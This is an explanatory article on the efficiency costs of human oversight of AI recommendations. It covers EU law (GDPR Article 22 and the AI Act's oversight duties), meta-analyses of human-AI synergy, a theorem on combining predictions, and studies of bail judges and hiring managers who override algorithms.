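# Efficiency costs of human oversight and interpretability in AI-supported decision making

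## Human control over AI recommendations: terms and kinds of cost

In many workplaces, a person makes the final decision after seeing an AI system's recommendation. A bank's loan officer, for example, sees a credit score that a model has calculated from the applicant's records, then approves or refuses the loan under her own name. Radiologists who read scans alongside an AI's markings and recruiters who use AI-ranked lists of candidates work similarly. Employers arrange work this way partly to catch the AI's mistakes. However, the officer's time costs money, and she will sometimes refuse a loan that the model had rightly recommended. Researchers in economics, psychology and computer science have tried to measure these losses in accuracy, time and money.

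A German dispute that reached the EU's Court of Justice shows how small the person's part in a decision can become. SCHUFA, a private company, calculates credit scores that banks use. The bank formally made the decision, but an insufficient score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal, according to the court's description quoted by the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023).

### Final say and override

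A person has the final say when an AI makes a recommendation and that person makes the binding decision. A loan officer who signs the decision has the final say, whether or not she has read the file. An override is a decision by that person that departs from the recommendation, such as granting a loan when the AI's score points to refusal, or the reverse. A person can have the final say for years and rarely override the AI.

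Having the final say does not make a person good at oversight. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, take four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own conduct (not being exhausted or drunk, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly. The final say supplies only the first. The employer has to provide for the other three through training, better information, bearable hours and work that holds a person's attention.

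### A points score and a list of reasons

How much the officer can know depends partly on the model. A black-box model is one whose users cannot follow how it turns inputs into outputs, perhaps because it has millions of adjustable numbers or because its owner keeps it secret. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output. An explanation is information given with a recommendation to tell the user why the model made it, though it does not have to describe how the model actually works.

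People easily confuse an interpretable model with an explanation. The following points score for small loans, with invented numbers, may help show the difference.

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| No missed payment in the last two years | +3 |
| More than two years in the current job | +2 |
| Savings that cover three monthly repayments | +1 |
| Debts above 40% of yearly income | −2 |

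The bank lends at 4 points or more. An applicant with a steady job, some savings, modest debts and one missed payment gets 2 + 1 = 3, so the recommendation is to refuse. The officer can redo that sum in her head and see that the missed payment took three points off his score. If she knows that the bank's own mistake caused the missed payment, she can add the three points back, which gives him 6 points and the loan. Her knowledge of the mistake is private information, which means a fact relevant to the case that the person has and the AI does not.

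Suppose a black-box model replaces the points score. It takes in four hundred facts and outputs one number, a 19% risk of default, which is above the bank's 15% limit. The officer cannot follow the calculation, so the vendor adds a second program that runs afterwards and lists the most influential features, which are the missed payment, debts and time in job. She could read the points score directly, but this list is another program's summary of the model, even though it looks much like the points table on screen. One simple way to produce such a list is to swap each fact in turn for a typical value, rerun the model and record how much the output changes. The officer cannot work out from the ranking alone what the risk would be without the missed payment, so somebody would have to run the model again to find out.

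The list can also mislead the loan officer. Suppose the black box amounts to a rule that refuses anyone with a missed payment or heavy debts, and an applicant has both. Changing either fact alone would not reverse the refusal, because the other is enough to cause it. A program that tests one fact at a time would therefore give each an influence of zero, although together they are the whole reason for the refusal. More careful methods average over many combinations of changes and would give each fact half the credit. That is fairer, but an officer who reads "half" may well conclude that clearing up the missed payment would bring the applicant halfway to a loan, when the applicant would still be refused because of the debts.

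### The kinds of cost

The most obvious cost of human control is an added error, which occurs when a person overrides a correct AI recommendation and makes the decision worse. People also prevent errors, so the net cost is the errors they add minus the errors they prevent.

Review also takes time. In workshops that Faas and colleagues ran with experts in psychology and computer science, participants had 20 minutes to check the marks that OpenAI's o4-mini model had given to 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The researchers set the time limit themselves and were mainly studying how to design the overseer's screen, so the 15 seconds is not an estimate of how long proper checking takes.

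Wages are the price of those minutes, so adding the two together would count the same cost twice. The hourly rate matters a good deal because people who can judge hard cases tend to be expensive. McClune (2026) writes in *AI's human in the loop means you* that senior staff who were let go now work for their old companies as contractors, often at a higher rate, supervising the software that replaced them. This is an opinion piece, not a survey, but the mechanism is plausible enough.

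Lost throughput is a separate kind of cost. A model can score 1,000 applications in minutes, but an officer who needs five minutes for each can review only 96 in an eight-hour day, which leaves 904 waiting. The bank can hire ten more officers and pay their wages, or it can let customers wait and lose some of them, a loss that payroll doesn't show. For some decisions, the delay causes most of the harm. A fraud check, for example, is worth little once the money has left the account.

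Another cost arises before officers review any recommendations. A developer may choose the points score over a black box that predicts defaults better, so that officers can follow the model. Recommendations then get slightly worse on average, including those no officer would have changed. Researchers disagree about how often developers have to give up accuracy in this way. The bank would bear the loss even if no officer reviewed the recommendations, so it is a cost of the choice of model rather than of giving officers the final decision.

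For the final say itself the useful quantity is the oversight cost. This is what an organisation loses per case when it gives a person the final say instead of letting the AI decide:

oversight cost = review time × wage + (added errors − prevented errors) × cost of an error

Both kinds of error enter as rates per case, and any harm from delay is added. In an invented example, a bank handles 1,000 applications, and an officer spends five minutes on each at €36 an hour, which costs €3 per case. She turns 20 right recommendations into wrong decisions and 30 wrong recommendations into right decisions. Each error costs the bank €500, so the net reduction of ten errors saves €5,000, or €5 per case. The oversight cost is therefore €3 − €5 = −€2 per case, and the bank gains from her review. If she had added 30 errors and prevented 20, the oversight cost would be €3 + €5 = €8 per case. Her hours are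 the same in both versions, so a study must measure both time and accuracy to show whether review pays.

Other costs, such as training the officers and building the review screen, are fixed. The bank pays them once or occasionally, however many applications come in. A €6,000 training course adds €6 to each case if the bank handles 1,000 applications, and €0.06 if it handles 100,000. Set-up may therefore be the main cost for a small lender, while review time and errors make up nearly all of the cost for a large one.

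### Why people keep the final say, and what EU law requires

Faas and colleagues give practical, ethical and legal reasons for oversight. A person can step in when the system fails and notice wrong or discriminatory outputs, and someone remains accountable. The law also requires oversight for some uses, and two laws matter most in the European Union.

The older of them is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An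 organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document, defines a decision as "solely" automated when no meaningful human intervention takes place. An officer who signs whatever appears on her screen would be unlikely to qualify. In the SCHUFA case, the company argued that it only calculates scores and that the bank makes the adverse decision. The Court of Justice of the EU rejected this. The National Law Review reports the court's finding that calculating the score is itself automated decision-making if the bank "draws strongly" on it. In *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the Court of Justice therefore permitted scoring only under certain conditions, and it left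 a court in Wiesbaden to determine whether German law contains a valid exception. A bank can thus pay an officer to sign every refusal and still have the score treated in law as the decision.

Article 22 may change, but the 2016 wording still applies for now. The European Commission has proposed moving away from the general ban and making automated decisions easier, according to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour and a critic of the plan. An early draft from the member states appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Four days later, the European Parliament still had no position, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait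 for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026).

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, goes into the overseer's job in more detail. Its strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the current legal text, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

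- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much;
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

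These abilities must be "appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Article 14 does not require an interpretable model. It also has no general rule that a person must check every output, which leaves some room for selective automation, where the AI decides some cases alone and people decide the rest. Article 22 of the GDPR may rule this out for loans, however. But for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the user acts on it, which roughly doubles the cost of review. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if the law treats double checking as disproportionate.

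Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at the workplace. Training and paperwork are largely fixed costs, but reviewers' wages recur with every case. The EDPS (2026), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, advises in a checklist on human intervention that the effort should match the risk, with formal and robust procedures for high-risk processing and lighter ones elsewhere.

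None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment and, as the National Law Review notes, credit assessment. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Legislators postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were running late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems for public authorities must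 comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

### Two opposite expectations

Both laws are based on the hope that a person will prevent harm, but they leave open whether that person improves decisions on average. Two opposite expectations are common, and simple arithmetic supports each.

Many people expect a person plus an AI to beat either alone. Suppose the AI is right in 90% of cases and the loan officer in 80%, and their errors are independent. Both are wrong in 10% × 20% = 2% of cases. An officer who always knew whose answer to trust would be right 98% of the time, and information that only she has might raise that figure further.

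Others expect that a person overseeing a more accurate AI can only make its decisions worse. This would happen if the officer in the same example had no idea which of the AI's recommendations were wrong. If she overrode a hundred recommendations at random, she would correct about ten and ruin about ninety. If she instead followed her own judgement whenever she and the AI disagreed, she would be right 80% of the time, the same as without the AI.

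The two calculations differ only in how well the officer picks the cases to override. In a yes-or-no decision where all errors are equally serious, her overrides improve accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases she picks, even if it is right in 90% of all cases. If the AI's accuracy rises to 99%, she may have to read a hundred recommendations to find one that is wrong.

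## Measuring the loss: human alone, AI alone and the two together

To find out how well people choose which recommendations to override, researchers need to measure the accuracy of people alone, the AI alone, and people deciding with the AI's recommendation, all on the same kind of case. Many studies don't measure the AI alone, so they can show that an AI helps people but not whether people using the AI are more accurate than the AI alone. An employer needs to know this before automating a decision.

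### Augmentation and synergy

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, write H for the performance of the human alone, AI for that of the AI alone and HAI for that of the two together. They define two kinds of success:

- augmentation: HAI > H
- synergy: HAI > max(H, AI)

Synergy is harder to achieve, because the pair has to beat whichever partner does better alone.

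Oversight cost depends on comparing HAI with AI alone. If the AI performs better alone than the person does, this is the same test as synergy. If the person performs better, the two tests can give different results. Suppose a loan officer is right in 85% of cases alone, her bank's model in 70%, and the officer with the model in 83%. Adding the officer improves on the model's accuracy by 13 percentage points. But there is neither augmentation nor synergy, and the bank would get the most accurate decisions by having her work without the model.

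### Oversight cost in two tasks

Vaccaro and her co-authors illustrate the difference with two tasks from an earlier experiment. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. In the other, they identified birds in photographs.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

With the AI's help, people's accuracy on hotel reviews was 14 points higher than when they worked alone, which is augmentation, but 4 points lower than the AI's own accuracy. Vendors and opponents of human review could each truthfully cite the figure that suits them. The bird task shows synergy, since people and the AI did better together than either did alone.

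These figures are enough to calculate the accuracy part of the oversight cost. Added errors minus prevented errors equals the error rate of the team (the person deciding with the AI's recommendation) minus the AI's error rate, so individual overrides don't need to be tracked.

Suppose it costs $1 per case for a person to check the AI's decisions on 1,000 hotel reviews. The AI alone makes 270 errors and the human and AI together make 310, so oversight costs $1,000 and adds 40 errors. It loses money however much an error costs. The total cost of oversight is $1.40 per case if each error costs $10, and $5 per case if each error costs $100.

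On bird images the team makes 100 errors, so oversight prevents 170. Oversight saves money once an error costs more than about $5.88 ($1,000 ÷ 170). At $100 per error, the oversight cost is −$16 per case, a saving of $16.

The $1 is only an illustration. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), who ran the experiment for *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, could not use their timing data. The times varied too much, probably because online workers take breaks. They paid $2 for a session of about 15 minutes with 30 items, or roughly 7 cents per item. At that rate, reviewing the bird images would be worth paying for once an error cost about 40 cents.

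### Why the same AI helped with birds and not with reviews

The AI in both tasks was a mock-up whose answers the researchers had fixed in advance. They told participants that it was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 22 of the 30 items. It made one error on the 20 ordinary items and seven on the ten items from two difficult groups. In the hotel task, these groups were reviews of fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks.

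Some participants saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw a warning on the ten difficult items that gave the AI's accuracy on items of that type. The 69% and 90% in the table appear to come from the participants who saw warnings, because Cabrera and colleagues report gains for that group centred on 14 points for reviews and 8 for birds. Without warnings, the AI's answer did not significantly raise overall accuracy in either task.

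The hotel participants could have done much better. Each review required a yes-or-no decision, so reversing the AI's answer on every review with a warning and following it on the rest would have given a score of 26 out of 30, or 87%. But the warnings made no significant difference to accuracy on the difficult reviews. People improved mainly because they followed the AI more often on the ordinary ones. Knowing that the AI is probably wrong about a short review seems to help little when someone doesn't know how to spot a fake.

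When identifying birds, people could often judge for themselves. But with two similar kinds of woodpecker, participants who saw only the AI's answer did worse than people without AI because they over-relied on it. The warnings brought accuracy back up. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that, in general, people who are better than an AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

A third task in the same experiment suggests that explanation is incomplete. People alone classified about 90% of satellite images correctly, well above the AI's 73%, but adding the AI did not significantly improve their accuracy. The researchers think there was too little room for improvement. Human review would still be more accurate than letting this AI decide alone, though an organisation might reasonably question whether the AI was worth paying for.

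### The results of 106 experiments

To see how common each pattern is, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled results from 106 experiments in 74 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Many had several conditions or measures, which gave 370 comparisons, or "effect sizes". In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

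Some experiments counted correct answers and others scored quality or measured time, so the researchers converted everything to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual results spread around the average:

g = J × (average of the team − average of the baseline) ÷ standard deviation

J is a correction slightly below 1 that matters mainly in small samples. A positive g means the team did better than the baseline. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

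A g of −0.23 means that the team did 0.23 standard deviations worse, not 23% worse. If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the loss is about 1.2 points, or 12 extra errors per 1,000 cases. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the loss is 46 extra errors per 1,000 cases. An employer therefore cannot put g directly into the cost formula and needs the error rates for its own task.

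The pooled results below compare the team with each of the three possible baselines.

| Group | Effect sizes | Against the better of the two | Against people alone | Against AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 | −0.53 |
| People better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 2.20 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 1.07 |
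| Explanation shown | 142 | −0.25 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| AI's confidence shown | 101 | −0.12 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Confidence not shown | 269 | −0.29 | 0.66 | 0.26 |

On average there was augmentation but no synergy. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.53 to 0.74 for augmentation and from −0.39 to −0.07 for synergy, so neither result looks like chance. The augmentation estimate of 0.64 may be too high, because there was some sign of publication bias in its favour. There was no such sign for synergy.

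How the team compared with its partners depended most on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When people were better, the team beat both partners by a medium-sized margin (0.46), but when the AI was better, the team fell short of it by a similar margin (−0.54). Averaging the two partners' abilities could not produce the gain, because an average never exceeds the better one.

Results also varied by type of task. Teams did worse than the better partner in decision tasks, where people chose among options or gave a number. In creation tasks, where people made something open-ended such as a text, the estimate for synergy was positive. With only 34 effect sizes, it was not significantly above zero, but it was significantly higher than the estimate for decision tasks. The researchers guess that this is because creation includes a lot of routine filling-in, which people can leave to the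 AI.

Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence (its own estimate of how likely it was to be right) made a significant difference. Designers had put much of their effort into these two features. The researchers suggest that the field should focus less on them and more on how people and AI divide the work. Only three of the experiments had assigned each partner separate parts of the task in advance. In one from 2021, physical therapists gave feedback on an AI's analysis of a patient, and the AI then produced an assessment that was 93% accurate, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone.

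### Is the average a reason to remove the person?

The figure of −0.23 compares the team with the better of the two partners, which is sometimes the person, so it does not show that organisations should let the AI decide. Compared with the AI alone, the team did better by an average of 0.30, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.62. So people did not make the AI's results worse on average, and may have made them slightly better.

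An employer would also have to know whether the human or the AI performs better before removing the other. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says that many organisations overestimate how well their present systems work. The article recommends randomised experiments that compare humans alone, AI alone and the two together. Her co-author Thomas Malone adds that giving up on combining humans and AI would be the wrong lesson.

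Results also varied so much that the average is a poor forecast for any one workplace. About 98% of the variation among the synergy results reflected real differences between experiments and conditions, not sampling error. Among 315 effect sizes for decision tasks scored by accuracy, the team beat both the human alone and the AI alone in 140 (44%), and beat the AI alone in 165 (52%).

The experiments are also not a random sample of real jobs. Researchers chose tasks that suited a study, and 164 of the 370 effect sizes came from online crowdworkers, who may know little about the task and have little at stake if they get it wrong. They also usually see only what is on the screen, whereas a professional may have private information about a case. The selection also left out tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone.

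The experiments also used AI from 2020 to 2023, some of it very simple. Those with "shallow" models, which include basic statistical ones, had an average synergy of −0.59, against −0.02 for deep learning. Average synergy rose from −0.56 in papers from 2020 to 0.11 in those from 2023, which may reflect better study designs or a different mix of tasks. Better AI could be easier to work with, but it will also outperform people more often, and human involvement has tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was the better of the two.

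Simple accuracy also gives all errors the same weight. Suppose a reviewer costs $1,000 for 1,000 cases and adds 40 minor errors at $10 each, but prevents two disasters that would cost $1,000 each. The oversight cost is $1,000 + $400 − $2,000 = −$600, so she saves money even though she makes the decisions less accurate overall. The 2024 paper makes the same point about radiology and bail, where rare errors can be extremely harmful. Its pooled figures cannot show how often people catch such errors.

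The case for removing the person is strongest where the AI is clearly more accurate on the employer's own cases and no single error would have serious consequences. In experiments where the AI alone outperformed the person alone, involving the person lowered performance on average, and that loss does not include the person's wages.

### Newer evidence on generative AI

The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents search for papers, read them, extract the results and update the analysis as new studies appear. The version of 26 October 2026 covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

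The pattern was similar. Augmentation averaged 0.53 (confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). Synergy averaged −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), or −0.20 without the outlying experiments. The apparent improvement between 2020 and 2023 has therefore not continued in experiments with generative AI.

Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, fewer than 9%, came with a measurement of the AI alone, and the synergy estimate depends entirely on these. The other effect sizes can show whether people benefit from generative AI, but not how much giving them the final say reduces performance.

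Two findings differ from the 2024 results. Experiments that gave people and AI separate parts of the work now showed significantly more synergy, and those with explanations showed more augmentation. Vaccaro and colleagues call these results exploratory. They tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may differ from those without in other ways.

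The automated method carries a risk of error, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves. A second AI system, from a different developer, agreed with 83% of the decisions on whether to include a paper after full reading. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers it rechecked. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so the models in it tend to be older than those now in use.

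Evidence for a single field can be limited, as it is in medicine. In a 2025 randomised trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians worked through diagnostic problems. They averaged 75% with their usual resources, 82% when a customised GPT system gave its opinion after theirs, and 85% when it gave its opinion first. The AI alone scored 90%. The clinicians clearly benefited from the AI, but the trial found no significant difference between their scores with it and the AI's score alone.

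Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten peer-reviewed studies that met their criteria by June 2025. In the three that allowed a comparison of working time, clinicians with AI took 0.4 minutes longer on average than clinicians without it, but the confidence interval ran from about 4 minutes faster to 5 minutes slower. Where studies also tested the AI alone, clinicians with AI did not always outperform it.

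*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) found that people working with either of two language models did better than they did alone, and better than that model did alone. It analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a model. People alone were right 55.5% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was right 71% of the time alone, and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B 39%. The paper estimates that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16.

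Even the weak model helped, so people cannot simply have been copying answers. They also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone. Riedl and Weidmann attribute this to conversation, in which a person can ask for a step in the reasoning, notice a mistake and try again.

They then applied the same method to a 2021 experiment in which 1,621 people received fixed AI advice with explanations and could not reply to it. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it. Those with advice achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain available to someone who always knew whose answer to take. In most workplaces, the person with the final say is in a position closer to this second experiment. A loan officer, for example, usually gets a score and perhaps some reasons. Letting her question the system might help, but the conversation would lengthen the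 review.

### Feedback and learning

People may also do badly in these experiments because they never find out when the AI was wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions with outcome feedback, in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. A typical study consisted of one session with about 30 cases and no practice, which probably gave participants little chance to learn the AI's weak spots.

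The researchers estimated average synergy at 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. The evidence for a difference was weak, and the interval for it just included zero. It was stronger among studies that showed explanations:

| Studies with AI explanations | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

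A credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the model and the data. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. An explanation may become useful once people have seen which kinds of explanation go with wrong answers. If so, the null result for explanations in the 2024 meta-analysis mixes a harmful effect in most studies with a helpful one in a few.

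That reading still needs a direct test, because none of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, and studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. The estimate for explanations combined with feedback is also based on only 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. Berger and colleagues ask for experiments that vary feedback.

### Why no simple rule for combining predictions is safe

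Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no rule people could be given instead of learning, such as "follow whoever is more confident", can be safe in general. The theorem covers yes-or-no decisions where all errors count equally. It assumes that everyone's predictions are calibrated, so that, for example, exactly 90% of the applicants to whom an officer gives a 90% chance of repaying do repay.

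A combining rule takes the predicted probabilities and returns a yes or a no. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate partner, whatever the cases are like. That sounds like a very modest demand. They prove that every reliable rule must always follow the same partner, except when another partner is completely certain. (The rule also has some freedom when the partner it follows gives exactly 50%, which makes no practical difference.)

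An invented example with 64 loan applicants shows how a sensible rule can fail.

| Applicants | Do they repay? | Officer's probability | AI's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Yes | 90% | 100% |
| 3 | No | 90% | 40% |
| 2 | Yes | 100% | 40% |
| 27 | Yes | 100% | 90% |
| 3 | No | 40% | 90% |
| 2 | Yes | 40% | 100% |

Both partners are perfectly calibrated. The officer gives 30 applicants a 90% chance of repaying, of whom 27 repay, and gives five a 40% chance, of whom two repay. If she lends whenever her probability is above 50%, she makes five errors, lending to three people who default and refusing two who would have repaid. The AI alone also makes five errors.

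Now suppose the bank averages the two probabilities and lends if the average is above 50%. It lends to all 64 applicants and makes six errors, more than either partner alone. It would make the same six errors if it followed the more confident partner. Both rules fail on the applicants who get 90% from one partner and 40% from the other. None of them repay, although 90% is accurate for the whole group that receives it. The officer can learn from calibration how often she is right overall, but not how often she is right when the AI disagrees.

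The proof uses the same idea. If a rule does not always follow a given partner, it must go against that partner at some combination of probabilities. Peng and colleagues construct a set of cases in which the rule is wrong at exactly that combination, then add other cases that keep everyone calibrated. They do this for each partner and mix the sets, which makes the rule less accurate than every partner.

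The exception for certainty can be valuable. If the bank follows the officer except when the AI is 100% sure, it makes only three errors, because the AI approves the two good applicants she would have refused. The bank can also reverse the roles, so that the AI decides and a person steps in only for obvious mistakes, such as an income with an extra zero. The guarantee does not hold at 95% certainty, and it also fails if people feel certain but are wrong, as they sometimes are.

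The theorem shows only that calibration alone cannot guarantee a successful combination, not that combinations usually fail. Combining the partners' judgements can work well if their errors are independent, but an officer and a model that read the same file will often make the same mistakes. The alternative is to learn from past cases how the two sets of predictions relate to outcomes. In the example, a bank that had done this would refuse everyone with one prediction of 90% and one of 40%, and would make no errors.

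Lenders cannot easily collect such records, because a loan may take years to default and a refused applicant cannot show that he would have repaid. The officer can therefore discover some of the bad loans she approved, but hardly any of the good ones she turned down.

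## What overriding recommendations costs in business, hiring and courts

A bank has to compare each of its officer's overrides with the decision it replaced to find out whether the overrides save money. The override loss is the difference in outcome between people's decisions and the system's recommendations in the cases where they differed. In the earlier example, the officer's 50 overrides in 1,000 cases saved the bank €5,000, so her override loss was −€100 per override, which is a gain. She overrode 5% of cases, so this equals −€5 per case across all cases, the figure included in the oversight cost.

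### Why the outcome is often missing

That calculation assumed the bank knew how every decision turned out, but a bank cannot observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, a term that *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. It also affects research on bail, because a defendant detained before trial has no chance to commit the misconduct that the algorithm predicts.

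A researcher could try to estimate the missing outcomes of detained defendants from defendants with the same recorded facts whom other judges released, but judges see things that aren't in the data. If a judge detained a man because he had threatened a witness, released defendants with identical files are probably safer than he is, and using their outcomes would make the algorithm look better than it is. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats such private information as a complication in addition to the missing outcomes.

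Another option is to calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose an algorithm would release 100 defendants, of whom judges released 80 and detained 20, and 12 of the 80 missed a court date or committed a new offence. If none of the 20 would have done so, the algorithm's misconduct rate is 12%. If all of them would have, it is 32%. A range that wide seldom shows whether the judges or the algorithm did better. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) applied this method to real bail decisions and found that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

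### Bail judges in a large American city

The way the court assigned its judges allowed a much more precise answer. The data covered 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm was a points score based on facts such as age and earlier arrests, and the judges had learned how it worked. They overrode 18% of its recommendations overall, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

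Judges worked in shifts, so defendants were assigned to them largely by chance, and lenient and strict judges saw similar people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some judges release 80% of low-score defendants and 12% of those released commit misconduct, while other judges release 90% and 13% of those released do. Extending the line to a 100% release rate gives 14%, which estimates the misconduct rate if the algorithm released all low-score defendants, including those whom strict judges detain. Kleinberg and colleagues had already used differences in leniency to compare judges with an algorithm, as *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes.

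Angelova and colleagues repeated the estimate at many score cut-offs, which let them compare each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm's designers but ranks defendants in the same order as the algorithm therefore shows no loss.

On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Judges released 83% of defendants, so this comes to about 20 more people with misconduct per 1,000 cases. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. Results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes, so the judges were probably not just focusing on the misconduct they cared about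 most. Angelova and colleagues reported the same percentages of judges in the 2025 journal version.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Randomising whether the decision-maker sees the recommendation also avoids the problem, without extrapolation. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) did this with 1,891 first-arrest cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. In each case, a judge either set cash bail or released the person on a signature. Whether the judge saw the recommendation from a points-based risk assessment was randomised.

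The following invented figures show why this works.

| Per 1,000 cases | With recommendation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature, no offence | 600 | 590 |
| Released on a signature, offence | 100 | 90 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 320 |

Nobody knows how many of the people in the last row would have behaved well without bail. But because the cases were split at random, the total number of people who would behave well is about the same in both columns. So if the judge released ten more of these people with the recommendation, about ten fewer had to post bail unnecessarily. The judge also released ten more people who went on to offend, so the total number of errors is about the same in both columns.

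In the real trial, the judge agreed with the algorithm in about 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation and 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it. The error rate did not change significantly. The algorithm decided no cases alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only put bounds on how it would have performed without the judge. Those bounds still showed that it would have set unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge, and made more errors overall when the outcome was violent crime. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results. The trial data were interim, and the researchers present the analysis mainly as an illustration of their method.

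Overriding therefore looks harmful in one court and helpful in the other. Part of the difference probably lies in what each study compared. In cases where the judge did not see its advice, the Wisconsin algorithm recommended cash bail 36.5% of the time, and the judge set it 25.2% of the time. Many of the judge's overrides therefore corrected for an algorithm that was too strict. The comparison at equal release rates would have removed that difference. A county could also remove it by raising the score at which the algorithm recommends bail. The Wisconsin error rate also counts an unnecessary bail payment as equal to a crime, which not everyone would accept.

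*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites an assessment that found a serious risk of bias in more than half of the studies it covered.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Outcomes are also missing in hiring, because employers never see how a rejected applicant would have worked out. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. An algorithm rated each applicant's answers to an online questionnaire green (best), yellow or red (worst). After the firms introduced this test, 445 managers, who were free to ignore the ratings, hired about 91,000 people from 400,000 applicants.

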